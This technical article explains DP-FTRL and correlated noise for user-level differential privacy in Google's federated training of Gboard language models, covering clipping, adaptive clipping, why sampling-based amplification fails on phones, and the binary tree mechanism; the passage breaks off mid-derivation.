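# DP-FTRL and correlated noise: user-level differential privacy in federated training of language models

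## Background: private training on data that stays with users

DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader) is a family of algorithms for training a machine-learning model on personal data while limiting what the finished model can reveal about any one person. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues proposed it in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) with federated learning in mind, where many phones train one shared model and the raw data stay on the phones. Its best-documented use is in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which had over a billion installs by 2018 according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). Google has used it to train and launch more than thirty Gboard language models, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024).

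Like other private training methods, DP-FTRL caps the size of each user's contribution and adds random noise. Unusually, it correlates the noise across training rounds so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise. It does this because an older method, DP-FedAvg, relies on an assumption about phones that does not hold in practice.

### A training round on phones

Gboard's next-word model is a small neural network that suggests the word a person is likely to type next. It learns in rounds from what people type. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a round in Google's production system.

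When a phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as home Wi-Fi, its software checks in with Google's server. The server picks a group of the phones that have checked in, typically a few hundred in 2019 and several thousand in later Gboard training, and sends the rest a suggested time to reconnect. Each chosen phone downloads instructions and the current model weights, trains the model on its own stored text, and uploads the resulting change in the weights. The server averages these changes, applies the average to the shared model, and starts the next round.

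This procedure goes by the name of federated averaging, or FedAvg. In symbols, phone $i$ starts round $t$ from the shared weights $\theta_t$ and takes several steps of ordinary gradient descent on batches $b$ of its own data, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta; b)$, where $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $\eta$ the step size. Its model update $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the weights it ends with and $\theta_t$. With $m$ phones in the round (the cohort size), the server computes

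$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i .$$

The version that Bonawitz and colleagues describe had about 1.4 million parameters. It converged after 3,000 rounds of training, which processed 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users over five days. Its first suggestion was right for 16.4% of words, compared with 13.0% for the older model based on counts of word sequences.

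### Why the finished model needs protection

The text stays on the phone, but the model trained on it is shared. Google's engineers can look at the weights after each round, and everyone who uses the keyboard receives the final model. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) assume that nobody can realistically control access to a model on millions of devices. Someone could probe the model until it completes a phrase that only one person ever typed.

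*The Secret Sharer* (2018) tested whether language models leak real secrets, using emails between employees of the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public during an investigation. Some emails contained credit card and social security numbers. The researchers trained a separate character-level language model for each employee who had sent at least one such number, then searched the models for likely number sequences. They recovered numbers of both kinds within a few hours. The privacy risk was higher than for a keyboard model, because each model learned from a few megabytes of one person's mail, whereas Gboard's model learns from the typing of a million people or more. Still, the result shows that a language model can store a number from its training data and reproduce it.

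### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns "the model does not give away any one person" into a statement about probabilities. Take a randomized training procedure $M$, and two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that are neighbours, meaning that they differ in one unit of data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

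$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta .$$

Let $S$ be the set of models that complete "my card number is" with Anna's digits. Suppose that training without Anna's data has a one in a million chance of producing such a model. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including her data can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is about 2.2%, plus $\delta$. The slack $\delta$ should be tiny, and Google uses $10^{-10}$ in its figures for Gboard. The bound holds whatever else the attacker knows about Anna.

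For training runs with many rounds, researchers often prefer a related measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). It starts from the Rényi divergence, a distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, with densities $p$ and $q$, that gives more weight to extreme differences as its order $\alpha$ grows:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{\ln \int p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x)^{1-\alpha}\, dx}{\alpha - 1}.$$

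A procedure $M$ satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if $D_\alpha(M(d) \,\|\, M(d')) \le \rho\alpha$ for all neighbours $d, d'$ and all $\alpha > 1$. Smaller $\rho$ means stronger protection. Privacy loss is easy to track across releases because the parameters add. If one release satisfies $\rho_1$-zCDP and another satisfies $\rho_2$-zCDP, the two together satisfy $(\rho_1 + \rho_2)$-zCDP. For any chosen $\delta$, $\rho$-zCDP also implies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$. Tighter conversions give somewhat lower values of $\varepsilon$.

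The standard way to achieve such a guarantee is the Gaussian mechanism. Let $f(d)$ be the vector that someone wants to release, and let its sensitivity be the most that it can move between neighbours, $\max \lVert f(d) - f(d')\rVert_2$. The mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation $\sigma$ times the sensitivity. The factor $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, and it alone determines the privacy cost:

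$$\rho = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose a server publishes how many of 100,000 phones typed a certain new word today. One phone can change the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 has little effect on a count of that size, and it gives $\rho = 1/200 = 0.005$, or $\varepsilon \approx 0.68$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. If the server publishes a fresh noisy count every day for a hundred days, $\rho$ adds up to 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ rises to about 7.3. Privacy loss accumulates in the same way when a model is trained over thousands of rounds, and the total is much larger.

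Further computation on the noisy output cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) state this post-processing rule formally in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*. Because of this rule, adding noise to the averaged update is enough to protect the model and any compressed copy or prediction derived from it.

### Whose data, and who adds the noise

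The definition does not specify what counts as one unit of data. Much of the early work on private machine learning used a single training example, which gives too little protection for typed text. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) point out that each typed word counts as an example, so one user may contribute many thousands, and a sensitive phrase may appear in them several times. They therefore use user-level differential privacy, in which two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing all of a single user's examples turns one into the other.

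An example-level privacy guarantee can in principle be extended to cover all of a user's data, but under zCDP $\rho$ grows with the square of the number of examples, so it is a million times larger for a user with a thousand examples. McMahan and colleagues judged this approach prohibitive. Federated averaging avoids the problem because everything a user contributes to a round arrives as a single update, so bounding that update bounds the user's contribution to the round. In Gboard's case, "user" means device, so a person with two phones counts as two users.

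Papers also differ in what they mean by "adding or removing" a user. Kairouz and colleagues replace the user's data with a blank record that contributes a zero update, which keeps the dataset the same size. Other work swaps one user's data for another's. An update can then change from one extreme to the opposite one, so the sensitivity doubles and the same noise gives a $\rho$ four times as large. Two published figures are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

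Differential privacy also leaves open who adds the noise. In *central* differential privacy, a server receives the true contributions and adds noise to their sum, so users have to trust the server. In *local* differential privacy, each phone adds noise before it sends anything, which requires far less trust but makes the result much less accurate. In the word-count example, if 100,000 phones each add noise with standard deviation 10, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 3,160. Gboard uses DP-FTRL as a central method, so the guarantee limits what people who see the model can learn about a user, and it assumes the server is honest.

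### DP-SGD and DP-FedAvg

DP-SGD, the private form of stochastic gradient descent, is the usual way to train a neural network under differential privacy. In each step it computes a gradient for every example in a batch $B$, shrinks any gradient longer than a clipping norm $\zeta$ down to that length, and adds Gaussian noise:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} \mathrm{clip}_\zeta\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_i)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2\zeta^2 I)\right).$$

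McMahan and colleagues carried the idea over to users with DP-FedAvg. Whole model updates take the place of gradients:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i} \mathrm{clip}_\zeta(\Delta_i) + z_t\right), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2\zeta^2 I),$$

with fresh noise $z_t$ in every round, independent of all the noise before it. In their version each user enters each round with a fixed probability $q$, independently of everybody else. The size of a round therefore varies. In the simplest case the server divides by the *expected* number of participants, since the actual number would itself depend on whether a given user had taken part.

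If an attacker knows which rounds a user took part in, the privacy losses from those rounds add up, so $k$ participations give a total privacy loss of $\rho = k/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. With $\sigma = 1$, each participation adds 0.5, and a thousand participations would leave the user with almost no protection.

Privacy amplification by sampling lets DP-FedAvg use less noise for the same privacy guarantee. If participants are chosen at random and the selection stays secret, the noisy average in most rounds contains nothing from any given user, and an attacker cannot tell which rounds include that user's data. Kairouz and colleagues give the rule that, when $m$ of $N$ users are drawn uniformly at random, the noise can be multiplied by $m/N$ for the same $\varepsilon$ per step.

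The effect over a long run is large. McMahan and colleagues calculated $\varepsilon$ for a million users, with about a thousand in each round and a noise multiplier of 1. It is 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after a thousand and 1.39 after ten thousand. In a thousand rounds, a user takes part once on average. If the attacker knew which round that was, the single participation would give $\rho = 0.5$, which converts to an $\varepsilon$ of about 6 at the same $\delta$. So most of the strength of the guarantee comes from the attacker not knowing who was drawn in each round. The guarantee weakens quickly as a larger share of the population takes part in each round. With ten thousand users in each round, $\varepsilon$ is 3.06 after a thousand rounds and 8.49 after ten thousand.

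### Why phones break the sampling assumption

The proof of amplification requires the number of users to be known, and the server must sample from all of them with known probabilities and keep the sample secret. This is tedious but feasible in a data centre. The server cannot sample this way from phones, because a phone takes part only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and those conditions depend on its owner's habits.

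*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes each device's availability as an unknown function of time, with a daily cycle that varies by geography and demographics. In a mostly US population, Bonawitz and colleagues observed four times as many phones taking part at the daily peak as at the daily low. Anna's chance of entering a given round may be zero at noon and considerable at two in the morning, and Google cannot quantify either chance. An attacker who knows when she charges her phone can rule out most rounds.

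The system itself further skews which phones take part. It gives lower priority to phones that have already participated. Between 6% and 10% of the chosen phones drop out before reporting, so the server invites about 130% of the number it needs and leaves out the slowest. The server also has no list of phones to draw from. Balle, Kairouz and colleagues (2020) note in *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins* that the server by design cannot address particular phones, and that the size of the population may be unknown. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, could only estimate the population size, at between 0.8 and 16.6 million devices depending on the language and region.

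The server can draw at random from the phones connected at the moment, as Google's did, but the amplification then depends on the size of that pool. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) gives the extreme case, in which a round needs 1,000 phones and exactly 1,000 are available. The server must then either take them all, which leaves no randomness in the selection, or stop training and wait.

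Google faced this problem when it trained a Spanish next-word model for Gboard with DP-FedAvg, using 20,000 phones a round for 2,000 rounds over about three weeks. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who reported the work in 2020, clipped updates and added noise as the algorithm prescribes, but stated no $\varepsilon$ because the server could not certify that the conditions of the proof held. Their settings imply a noise multiplier of 0.8, which without amplification gives a privacy loss of $\rho \approx 0.78$ for every round a phone joins. For a phone that joined once a night for three weeks, the total $\rho$ would be about 16, equivalent to an $\varepsilon$ above 50.

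Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the model for memorisation instead of proving a privacy guarantee. They planted 27 random five-word phrases on 189 simulated phones, which joined the real training run about 1,150 times each, far more often than any genuine phone. They checked whether the model favoured the planted phrases over random ones, or produced them when given the first two words. They report that the model withstood thousands of insertions of such phrases. This is good evidence against crude memorisation, and testing the running system can catch software bugs that a proof about the algorithm would not reveal. However, they acknowledge that the test cannot rule out a cleverer attack.

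Balle and colleagues tried to preserve privacy amplification by having each phone pick a random time slot in which to offer its update. The server does not need to know the population size, and they proved amplification comparable to that of ordinary sampling. But McMahan and Thakurta concluded that the scheme would have required complex changes to Google's production system and that it, too, depended on having many phones available.

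According to McMahan and Thakurta, Google needed a method that could keep training as the number of available phones rose and fell, maintain its privacy guarantee however that number changed, and let each phone decide when to check in. Together, these requirements rule out any method that relies on a secret random draw of phones.

Dropping amplification from DP-FedAvg satisfies all three, provided each phone limits how often it joins, but the model gets worse. The weights after $t$ rounds are the starting weights plus the running total of all updates so far, so the noise accumulates too. Independent noise of equal size in each of 2,000 rounds adds up to about 45 times the noise of a single round, and without amplification each round's noise must already be large. Kairouz and colleagues designed DP-FTRL to keep the noise in the running total small even when the attacker knows which phones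 took part in each round.

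## Clipping: limiting what one user can contribute

Like DP-FedAvg, DP-FTRL clips model updates before adding noise, because unusual text can produce an update of any length. Each phone clips its own update $\Delta$ before uploading it. With clipping norm $\zeta$, it sends

$$\mathrm{clip}_\zeta(\Delta) = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\zeta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2}\right),$$

where the length $\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An update no longer than $\zeta$ stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length $\zeta$.

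Suppose a model has only two weights and $\zeta = 5$. Anna's phone computes the update $(6, 8)$, which has length 10, so it halves the update and sends $(3, 4)$. Ben's update $(3, 0)$ and Carla's $(0, -2)$ are shorter than 5, so their phones send them unchanged. The sum is $(6, 2)$. Without Anna it would be $(3, -2)$, so her data moved it by $(3, 4)$, a distance of 5. If her phone had computed $(600, 800)$, it would still have sent $(3, 4)$. No user's data can move the sum by more than 5, so the sum's sensitivity is $\zeta$, which is why the noise has standard deviation $\sigma\zeta$.

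### Why phones clip the whole update

A phone takes many gradient steps between download and upload. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments on Reddit posts, each user's 1,600 words and punctuation marks were split into 20 batches per round. A phone could clip each of the 20 gradients to some length $c$, and with step size $\eta$ the whole update could then be no longer than $20\eta c$. But an update reaches that length only if all 20 steps point the same way, and the noise would have to be large enough for that case, however rare. The limit would also grow with the amount of text on the phone. Clipping the whole update once, at the end, gives the same limit for any number of steps.

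Clipping every step would not add any protection either, because the intermediate steps never leave the phone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, and add that clipping and adding noise to those steps makes the model considerably worse. They also advise against clipping the trained weights instead of the change in the weights. The weights usually have a much larger norm than the change, so they need a larger clipping norm and more noise. For any fixed clipping norm, they construct a simple problem on which federated averaging with clipped weights never reaches the best solution.

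A phone can also clip each layer's part of the update separately. McMahan and colleagues limited the part for each of their model's 11 parameter vectors to a norm of $\zeta/\sqrt{11}$, which keeps the norm of the whole update within $\zeta$. Gboard's algorithm clips the update as a single vector.

### Bias against noise

In the example, the average of the three original updates is $(3, 2)$, and the average after clipping is about $(2, 0.67)$. The clipped average is shorter, and its direction is further from that of Anna's update, because clipping shortened only hers. Adding more users does not remove this bias. If people who write in a certain dialect tend to produce long updates because the model predicts their text badly, clipping reduces their influence in every round.

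Raising $\zeta$ to 10 would remove the bias in the example and double the noise. In Gboard's settings, with a norm of 5, a noise multiplier of 7 and 6,500 phones in a round, a single draw of noise has a standard deviation of $7 \times 5 / 6500 \approx 0.0054$ per weight in the average update. Over the 2.4 million weights of the smallest Gboard next-word models, this gives a noise vector of length 8.3, while the average of the clipped updates can be no longer than 5. Training still works because the updates from successive rounds tend to point in similar directions, while the noise has no preferred direction.

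An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the effect of the bias over many rounds. Three users train a single number $x$, with losses $\tfrac12(x-4)^2$, $\tfrac12(2x-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(6x+1)^2$. The sum of the losses is smallest at $x = 0$. If each user takes one gradient step per round, ordinary averaging ends at 0. With a clipping norm of 1, it ends at $\tfrac12$, which minimizes the second user's loss, because the other two users' clipped updates are equal and opposite and cancel out.

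Clipping can also help. If each user trains all the way to their own preferred value before uploading, ordinary averaging ends at $\tfrac{13}{9}$, the mean of the three preferred values, while clipped averaging ends at $\tfrac23$, closer to the optimum. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) saw a similar effect when they trained models with clipping but no noise. Clipping improved the result on three of six benchmark tasks.

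The accuracy lost to clipping depends on how different the users are. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers without noise, setting the clipping norm to half the average update length. AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 4.8% when all users had the same mix of images, and by 7.3% when the mixes differed. For the newer ResNet-18, the losses were 0.5% and 1.6%, and users' updates were also more alike in length. The researchers attribute part of the bias from clipping to randomness in each phone's gradient steps, which a phone can remove by using all its data in every step. They attribute the rest to differences in users' typical update lengths, and call this part unavoidable.

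*Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2026) gives a more favourable bound, in which doubling either the clipping norm or the number of examples per user halves the bias term from clipping. But the proof assumes that all users' data come from one distribution, so that with enough data their average gradients become nearly identical. Keyboard users write differently from one another, so their average gradients would still differ even with more text per phone.

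### The norm and the server learning rate

The server usually multiplies the noisy average by a learning rate $\eta_s$ of its own before applying it to the model. Suppose that $\zeta$ is so low that every phone has to clip. Each update then equals $\zeta u_i$, where $u_i$ has length 1, and the change to the model is

$$\frac{\eta_s}{m}\left(\sum_i \zeta u_i + \zeta\sigma z_t\right) = \frac{\eta_s \zeta}{m}\left(\sum_i u_i + \sigma z_t\right),$$

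with $z_t$ standing for noise of standard size. Only the product $\eta_s\zeta$ matters. Halving the norm and doubling the learning rate leaves the training run exactly as it was, so a still lower norm no longer improves the ratio of signal to noise. At the other extreme, once $\zeta$ exceeds nearly all update lengths, raising it adds noise and no signal.

It therefore makes sense to tune the two together. Xu and colleagues did so and found that the quality of Gboard's models depended little on the norm. The learning rate on the phones matters too, because it affects how long the updates are. McMahan and colleagues warn that anyone who changes it should retune the norm.

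A clipping norm that works for one task can be useless for another. In the six tasks that Andrew and colleagues studied, typical update lengths ranged from 0.22 to 135. McMahan and colleagues used a norm of 15 for several of their Reddit models, whereas *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) used 1 for next-word prediction on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The best norm can also change during training. On Reddit, norms between 10 and 12.6 worked well early on, but after 4,885 rounds a norm of 7.9, with proportionally less noise, worked better.

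### Letting the norm follow the updates

Andrew and colleagues proposed to keep the norm at a chosen quantile of the update lengths, by default the median, and to estimate that quantile privately during training. Along with its clipped update, each phone sends one bit, $b_i$. The bit is 1 if the update was no longer than the current norm $\zeta_t$ before clipping, and 0 otherwise. The server adds up the bits, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and divides by $m$. The result $\tilde b_t$ estimates the share of updates that fit within the norm. With a target share $\gamma$, the server sets

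$$\zeta_{t+1} = \zeta_t \exp\big(-0.2\,(\tilde b_t - \gamma)\big).$$

If 80% of the updates fit within the clipping norm and the target is 50%, the norm falls by about 6%. If none fit, it rises by about 10%, so a norm that starts ten times too low reaches the right level in roughly 25 rounds. Andrew and colleagues advise starting low, because a norm that starts too high adds a lot of noise before it falls.

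The bit discloses something about the user, so it uses up some privacy. To keep the cost low, the server can count each bit as $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. One user then moves the count by at most $\tfrac12$, which gives the count a noise multiplier of $2\sigma_b$. Let $\sigma_\Delta$ be the noise multiplier for the updates themselves. Since zCDP costs add up, releasing both costs the same as one fixed-norm round with multiplier $\sigma$ if

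$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\Delta^2} + \frac{1}{2(2\sigma_b)^2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma_\Delta = \left(\sigma^{-2} - (2\sigma_b)^{-2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

Andrew and colleagues recommend $\sigma_b = m/20$, which puts the estimated share within 0.1 of the true share about 95% of the time. With 100 users and $\sigma = 1$, this raises the noise on the updates by 0.5%. For Gboard, where $m = 6500$, $\sigma_b = 325$ and $\sigma = 7$, the formula gives $\sigma_\Delta \approx 7.0004$, an increase of less than 0.01%.

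On five of the six tasks, clipping to the median did about as well as the best fixed norm chosen in hindsight. On Stack Overflow next-word prediction, for example, both reached 24.4% accuracy. The exception was a logistic-regression task on Stack Overflow data, where very aggressive clipping worked best. The best fixed norm scored 56.1 on that task, and clipping to the median scored 51.5.

### Why Gboard settled on a fixed norm

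DP-FedAvg can change the clipping norm $\zeta_t$ in every round because each round has its own noise, which the server scales to $\sigma\zeta_t$ to keep the noise multiplier at $\sigma$. In the original DP-FTRL, which organises its noise in a binary tree, one noise value protects the sum of the updates over a whole block of rounds. The privacy calculation assumes that a user who takes part once in the block can move this sum by at most $\zeta$. If the norm rose from 1 to 5 partway through the block but the noise was still scaled for 1, a user who joined after the change could move the sum five times as far as the calculation assumes, and the privacy loss $\rho$ for that sum would be 25 times as large. Scaling the noise for a norm of 5 from the start would restore the guarantee, but the early updates, which phones had clipped to 1, would then have five times the noise they need.

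Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using restarts, in which the server discards the old tree and begins a new one. Phones report their bits in every round, and the server keeps a running estimate of the median, but the clipping norm changes only at a restart. The published algorithm schedules restarts for rounds 128, 1,152, 2,176 and so on.

The estimated median stabilized during training of the UK English next-word model, so Xu and colleagues chose a fixed clipping norm of 5. The adaptive run eventually matched the fixed-norm run's accuracy, but with a slightly weaker privacy guarantee. The restarts probably account for most of that difference, since the bits add so little noise.

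Adaptive clipping failed completely on the German next-word model, and training made no progress for the first 1,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues give no cause. A bad clipping norm adopted at round 128 could explain the length of the stall, because the phones would have had to use it until round 1,152. Overall, they found that a fixed norm gave equal or slightly better models and was more robust with large cohorts.

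Google therefore used adaptive clipping mainly to estimate the clipping norm. It did this in runs with 500 phones per round, which it also used to tune the server learning rate, and then fixed the norm for the final run with 6,500 phones per round. The tuned values were similar for all the Gboard language models, so further tuning seemed unnecessary. Xu and colleagues describe the privacy loss from these tuning runs as modest, and the published privacy figures leave it out.

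### Adaptive clipping in 2026

*DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does count the privacy budget used for tuning. It describes a method, developed at Samsung, for fine-tuning language models under user-level privacy. In the first round, each phone tries several clipping norms on its own data and votes for the one that works best, and the server picks the norm with the most votes in a noisy count. After that, the norm shrinks in proportion to the model's loss on public data, so adjusting it uses no further privacy budget.

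Mehmood and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters to classify sentence sentiment. Because the competing methods needed tuning, they let each spend only a third of the total $\varepsilon$ on the final run. At $\varepsilon = 4$, DP-LAC reached 78.1% accuracy, a fixed norm 66.8% and the quantile method 55.3%, compared with 92.3% without privacy. The comparison puts the quantile method at a disadvantage because they did not tune its starting norm, which they suggest is the likely reason for its poor result. DP-LAC's choice of norm could also be improved, since a search that ignored privacy found a starting norm that gave 86.8%.

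DP-LAC cannot be applied directly to DP-FTRL, because it changes the clipping norm from round to round and relies on random sampling of users. Research on newer forms of correlated noise still assumes a fixed norm. For example, *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025) keeps the norm fixed, although it designs the noise for a learning rate that changes during training. When most updates are longer than the norm, lowering the learning rate has much the same effect as lowering the norm.

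## Tree aggregation: the original DP-FTRL algorithm

DP-FTRL is named after follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), a method from online learning, where a learner has to choose a model before it sees each new piece of data. FTRL chooses the model that minimizes the total loss on all the data so far plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Without the penalty, the chosen model can change drastically from one round to the next.

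### Why the model depends only on running totals

The usual form of FTRL replaces each past loss with a linear approximation, so that the learner only has to remember gradients. Let $g_i$ be the clipped gradient from round $i$, and let $s_t = g_1 + \dots + g_t$ be the running total, or prefix sum. The next model is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \left( \langle s_t, \theta\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 \right),$$

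where $\langle s_t, \theta\rangle$ is the inner product and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the weights can take any value, the minimum is where the derivative $s_t + \lambda\theta$ equals zero, so $\theta_{t+1} = -s_t/\lambda$. Subtracting the same formula for the round before gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, g_t ,$$

which is ordinary gradient descent with step size $1/\lambda$. Training here starts from zero weights. To start from other weights, the learner penalizes the distance from those instead.

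In federated training, the negated sum of the phones' clipped updates replaces $g_t$. The users' data then affect the model only through the running totals $s_1, \dots, s_n$. If the server computes noisy versions of these totals that satisfy differential privacy, every model it derives from them has the same guarantee by post-processing.

### A binary tree of noisy sums

The server can make running totals private in two simple ways. It can add noise to each round's sum and then add up the noisy sums, as in DP-FedAvg, so the total after $n$ rounds contains $n$ separate noise terms. Or it can add fresh noise to each total. Each total then contains only one noise term, but a user who joins in round 1 changes all $n$ totals, so the noise needs $n$ times the variance. The final total is equally noisy either way.

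Two groups independently found a much better method: a counter whose error grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of time steps. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, considered a website where people report flu symptoms and health officials want an up-to-date count. Chan, Shi and Song (2010), in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*, considered websites that continually publish statistics such as lists of popular items. Dwork and colleagues credit Ilya Mironov, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith with suggesting an approach close to the published one, which improved on their first attempt.

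The method computes noisy sums over blocks of rounds. For eight rounds, the server keeps one sum for each single round, one for each of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, one for each of the halves 1–4 and 5–8, and one for all eight rounds. These 15 sums form a binary tree, with the single rounds as leaves and the sum of all eight as the root. Each node has its own independent noise. To get a running total, the server adds up the largest blocks that exactly cover the rounds so far:

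| Round | In binary | Noisy sums that make up the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 11 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 101 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 110 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | 111 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 1000 | 1–8 |

The total at round 7 contains three noise terms instead of seven. The number of terms always equals the number of 1s in the round number's binary form, because each 1 stands for a block of rounds whose length is a power of two.

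The drawback is that each update now appears in several sums. If Anna's phone takes part in round 3, her update enters the sums for rounds 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. Someone who saw all 15 noisy sums would see four that include her update, each with different noise. The noise on each node therefore needs four times the variance to protect her as well as a single noisy sum would.

### The algorithm and its privacy guarantee

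Kairouz and colleagues combined the tree with FTRL. Before training, the server gives each node of the tree independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\zeta$ per weight. In each round $t$, training then goes as follows:

1. The phones compute and clip their updates, and the server adds them up to get $g_t$.
2. The server adds $g_t$ to each node on the path from leaf $t$ to the root.
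3. It reads the noisy running total $\tilde s_t$ off the tree, as in the table above.
4. It computes the next model from the FTRL formula, with $\tilde s_t$ in place of $s_t$.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives the privacy cost when each user takes part at most once in $n$ rounds. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,\lceil \log_2(n+1)\rceil}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = \frac{\lceil \log_2(n+1)\rceil}{2\sigma^2}.$$

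The result follows because one update enters at most $\lceil\log_2(n+1)\rceil$ nodes that the server can use, and each node, a sum with Gaussian noise, adds $1/(2\sigma^2)$ to $\rho$. For $n=8$ the formula gives four nodes, as in Anna's case. For $n=7$ it gives three, because training ends before the root is complete. A run of 2,000 rounds with a noise multiplier of 7 gives $\rho = 11/98 \approx 0.11$, or $\varepsilon \approx 3.3$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$.

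This count covers only Anna's own update. Her data also change the model that later phones download, and therefore those phones' updates. Pillutla and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise this indirect influence causes no additional privacy loss, so the analysis can treat the sequence of models as fixed in advance. Intuitively, her data affect later phones only through models that already contain the noise. This simplification is not valid for every privacy mechanism. For the tree, Kairouz and colleagues trace the result to a 2013 paper on private online learning by Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta.

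The proof does not depend on the order in which users take part, so the algorithm is suitable for phones that connect on their own schedule. The bound would be the same even if an attacker knew which phones joined each round or chose the order. The guarantee also holds for any loss function, including the non-convex losses of neural networks, because clipping limits the length of every update, regardless of the model.

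### How fast the noise grows

To compare methods at the same level of privacy, we measure noise variance relative to the variance that would protect a single update released once. We assume that training lasts 2,000 rounds, each user takes part in one, and there is no privacy amplification.

With independent noise, the variance in the running total grows by one unit per round and reaches 2,000 units, a standard deviation of about 45. In the tree, each node needs noise with a variance of 11 units, because an update can enter 11 nodes. The number 2,000 has six ones in binary, so the final total is the sum of six nodes and has a variance of 66 units, a standard deviation of about 8. The worst rounds need ten nodes, which gives a variance of 110 units.

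The tree's total is noisier at first, with 11 units of variance after round 1 compared with 1 for independent noise. From round 64 onwards, it always has less variance than independent noise. In a run of only eight rounds, the tree has little benefit, since its total at round 7 has 12 units of variance compared with 7 for independent noise.

The variance of the accumulated noise grows linearly with the number of rounds under independent noise, but no faster than the square of the logarithm of that number with the tree. Doubling the length of a run adds one level to the tree. Kairouz and colleagues also compared the tree with amplified DP-SGD, which relies on a secret random sample. After one pass through the data, the two methods' accumulated noise is of the same order, apart from logarithmic factors, so the tree avoids the need for secret sampling with fairly little extra noise.

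Dwork and colleagues showed in 2010 that the error of any private counter must grow at least as fast as $\log n$. With Gaussian noise, the tree's largest error over all $n$ totals grows as $(\log n)^{3/2}$, and for years it was not known whether another method could do better. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no mechanism can improve on this rate, even one that sees the whole data stream in advance.

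The largest error matters most for monitoring, but Bairaktari and colleagues consider the root-mean-square error over all rounds more relevant for machine learning. According to their account of earlier work, the mean squared error has to grow as $(\log n)^2$, and the tree matches that rate too. For long runs, other methods can therefore improve on the tree only by constant factors. The tree is a special case of the matrix factorization mechanisms, and others in that family have better constants.

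### Noise that cancels earlier noise

Let $b_t$ be the noise in the running total after round $t$, with $b_0 = 0$. The model is then $\theta_{t+1} = -(s_t + b_t)/\lambda$, and subtracting the formula for the previous round gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{1}{\lambda}\big(g_t + b_t - b_{t-1}\big).$$

DP-FTRL is therefore the same as noisy gradient descent in which round $t$ adds the noise $b_t - b_{t-1}$. A training program can keep its usual gradient step and change only how it generates the noise.

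The eight-round example shows how the cancellation works. Write $z_{1\text{–}4}$ for the noise on the sum of rounds 1 to 4, and so on. The total at round 7 contains $z_{1\text{–}4} + z_{5\text{–}6} + z_7$, and the total at round 8 contains only $z_{1\text{–}8}$. In round 8 the server therefore adds

$$b_8 - b_7 = z_{1\text{–}8} - z_{1\text{–}4} - z_{5\text{–}6} - z_7 .$$

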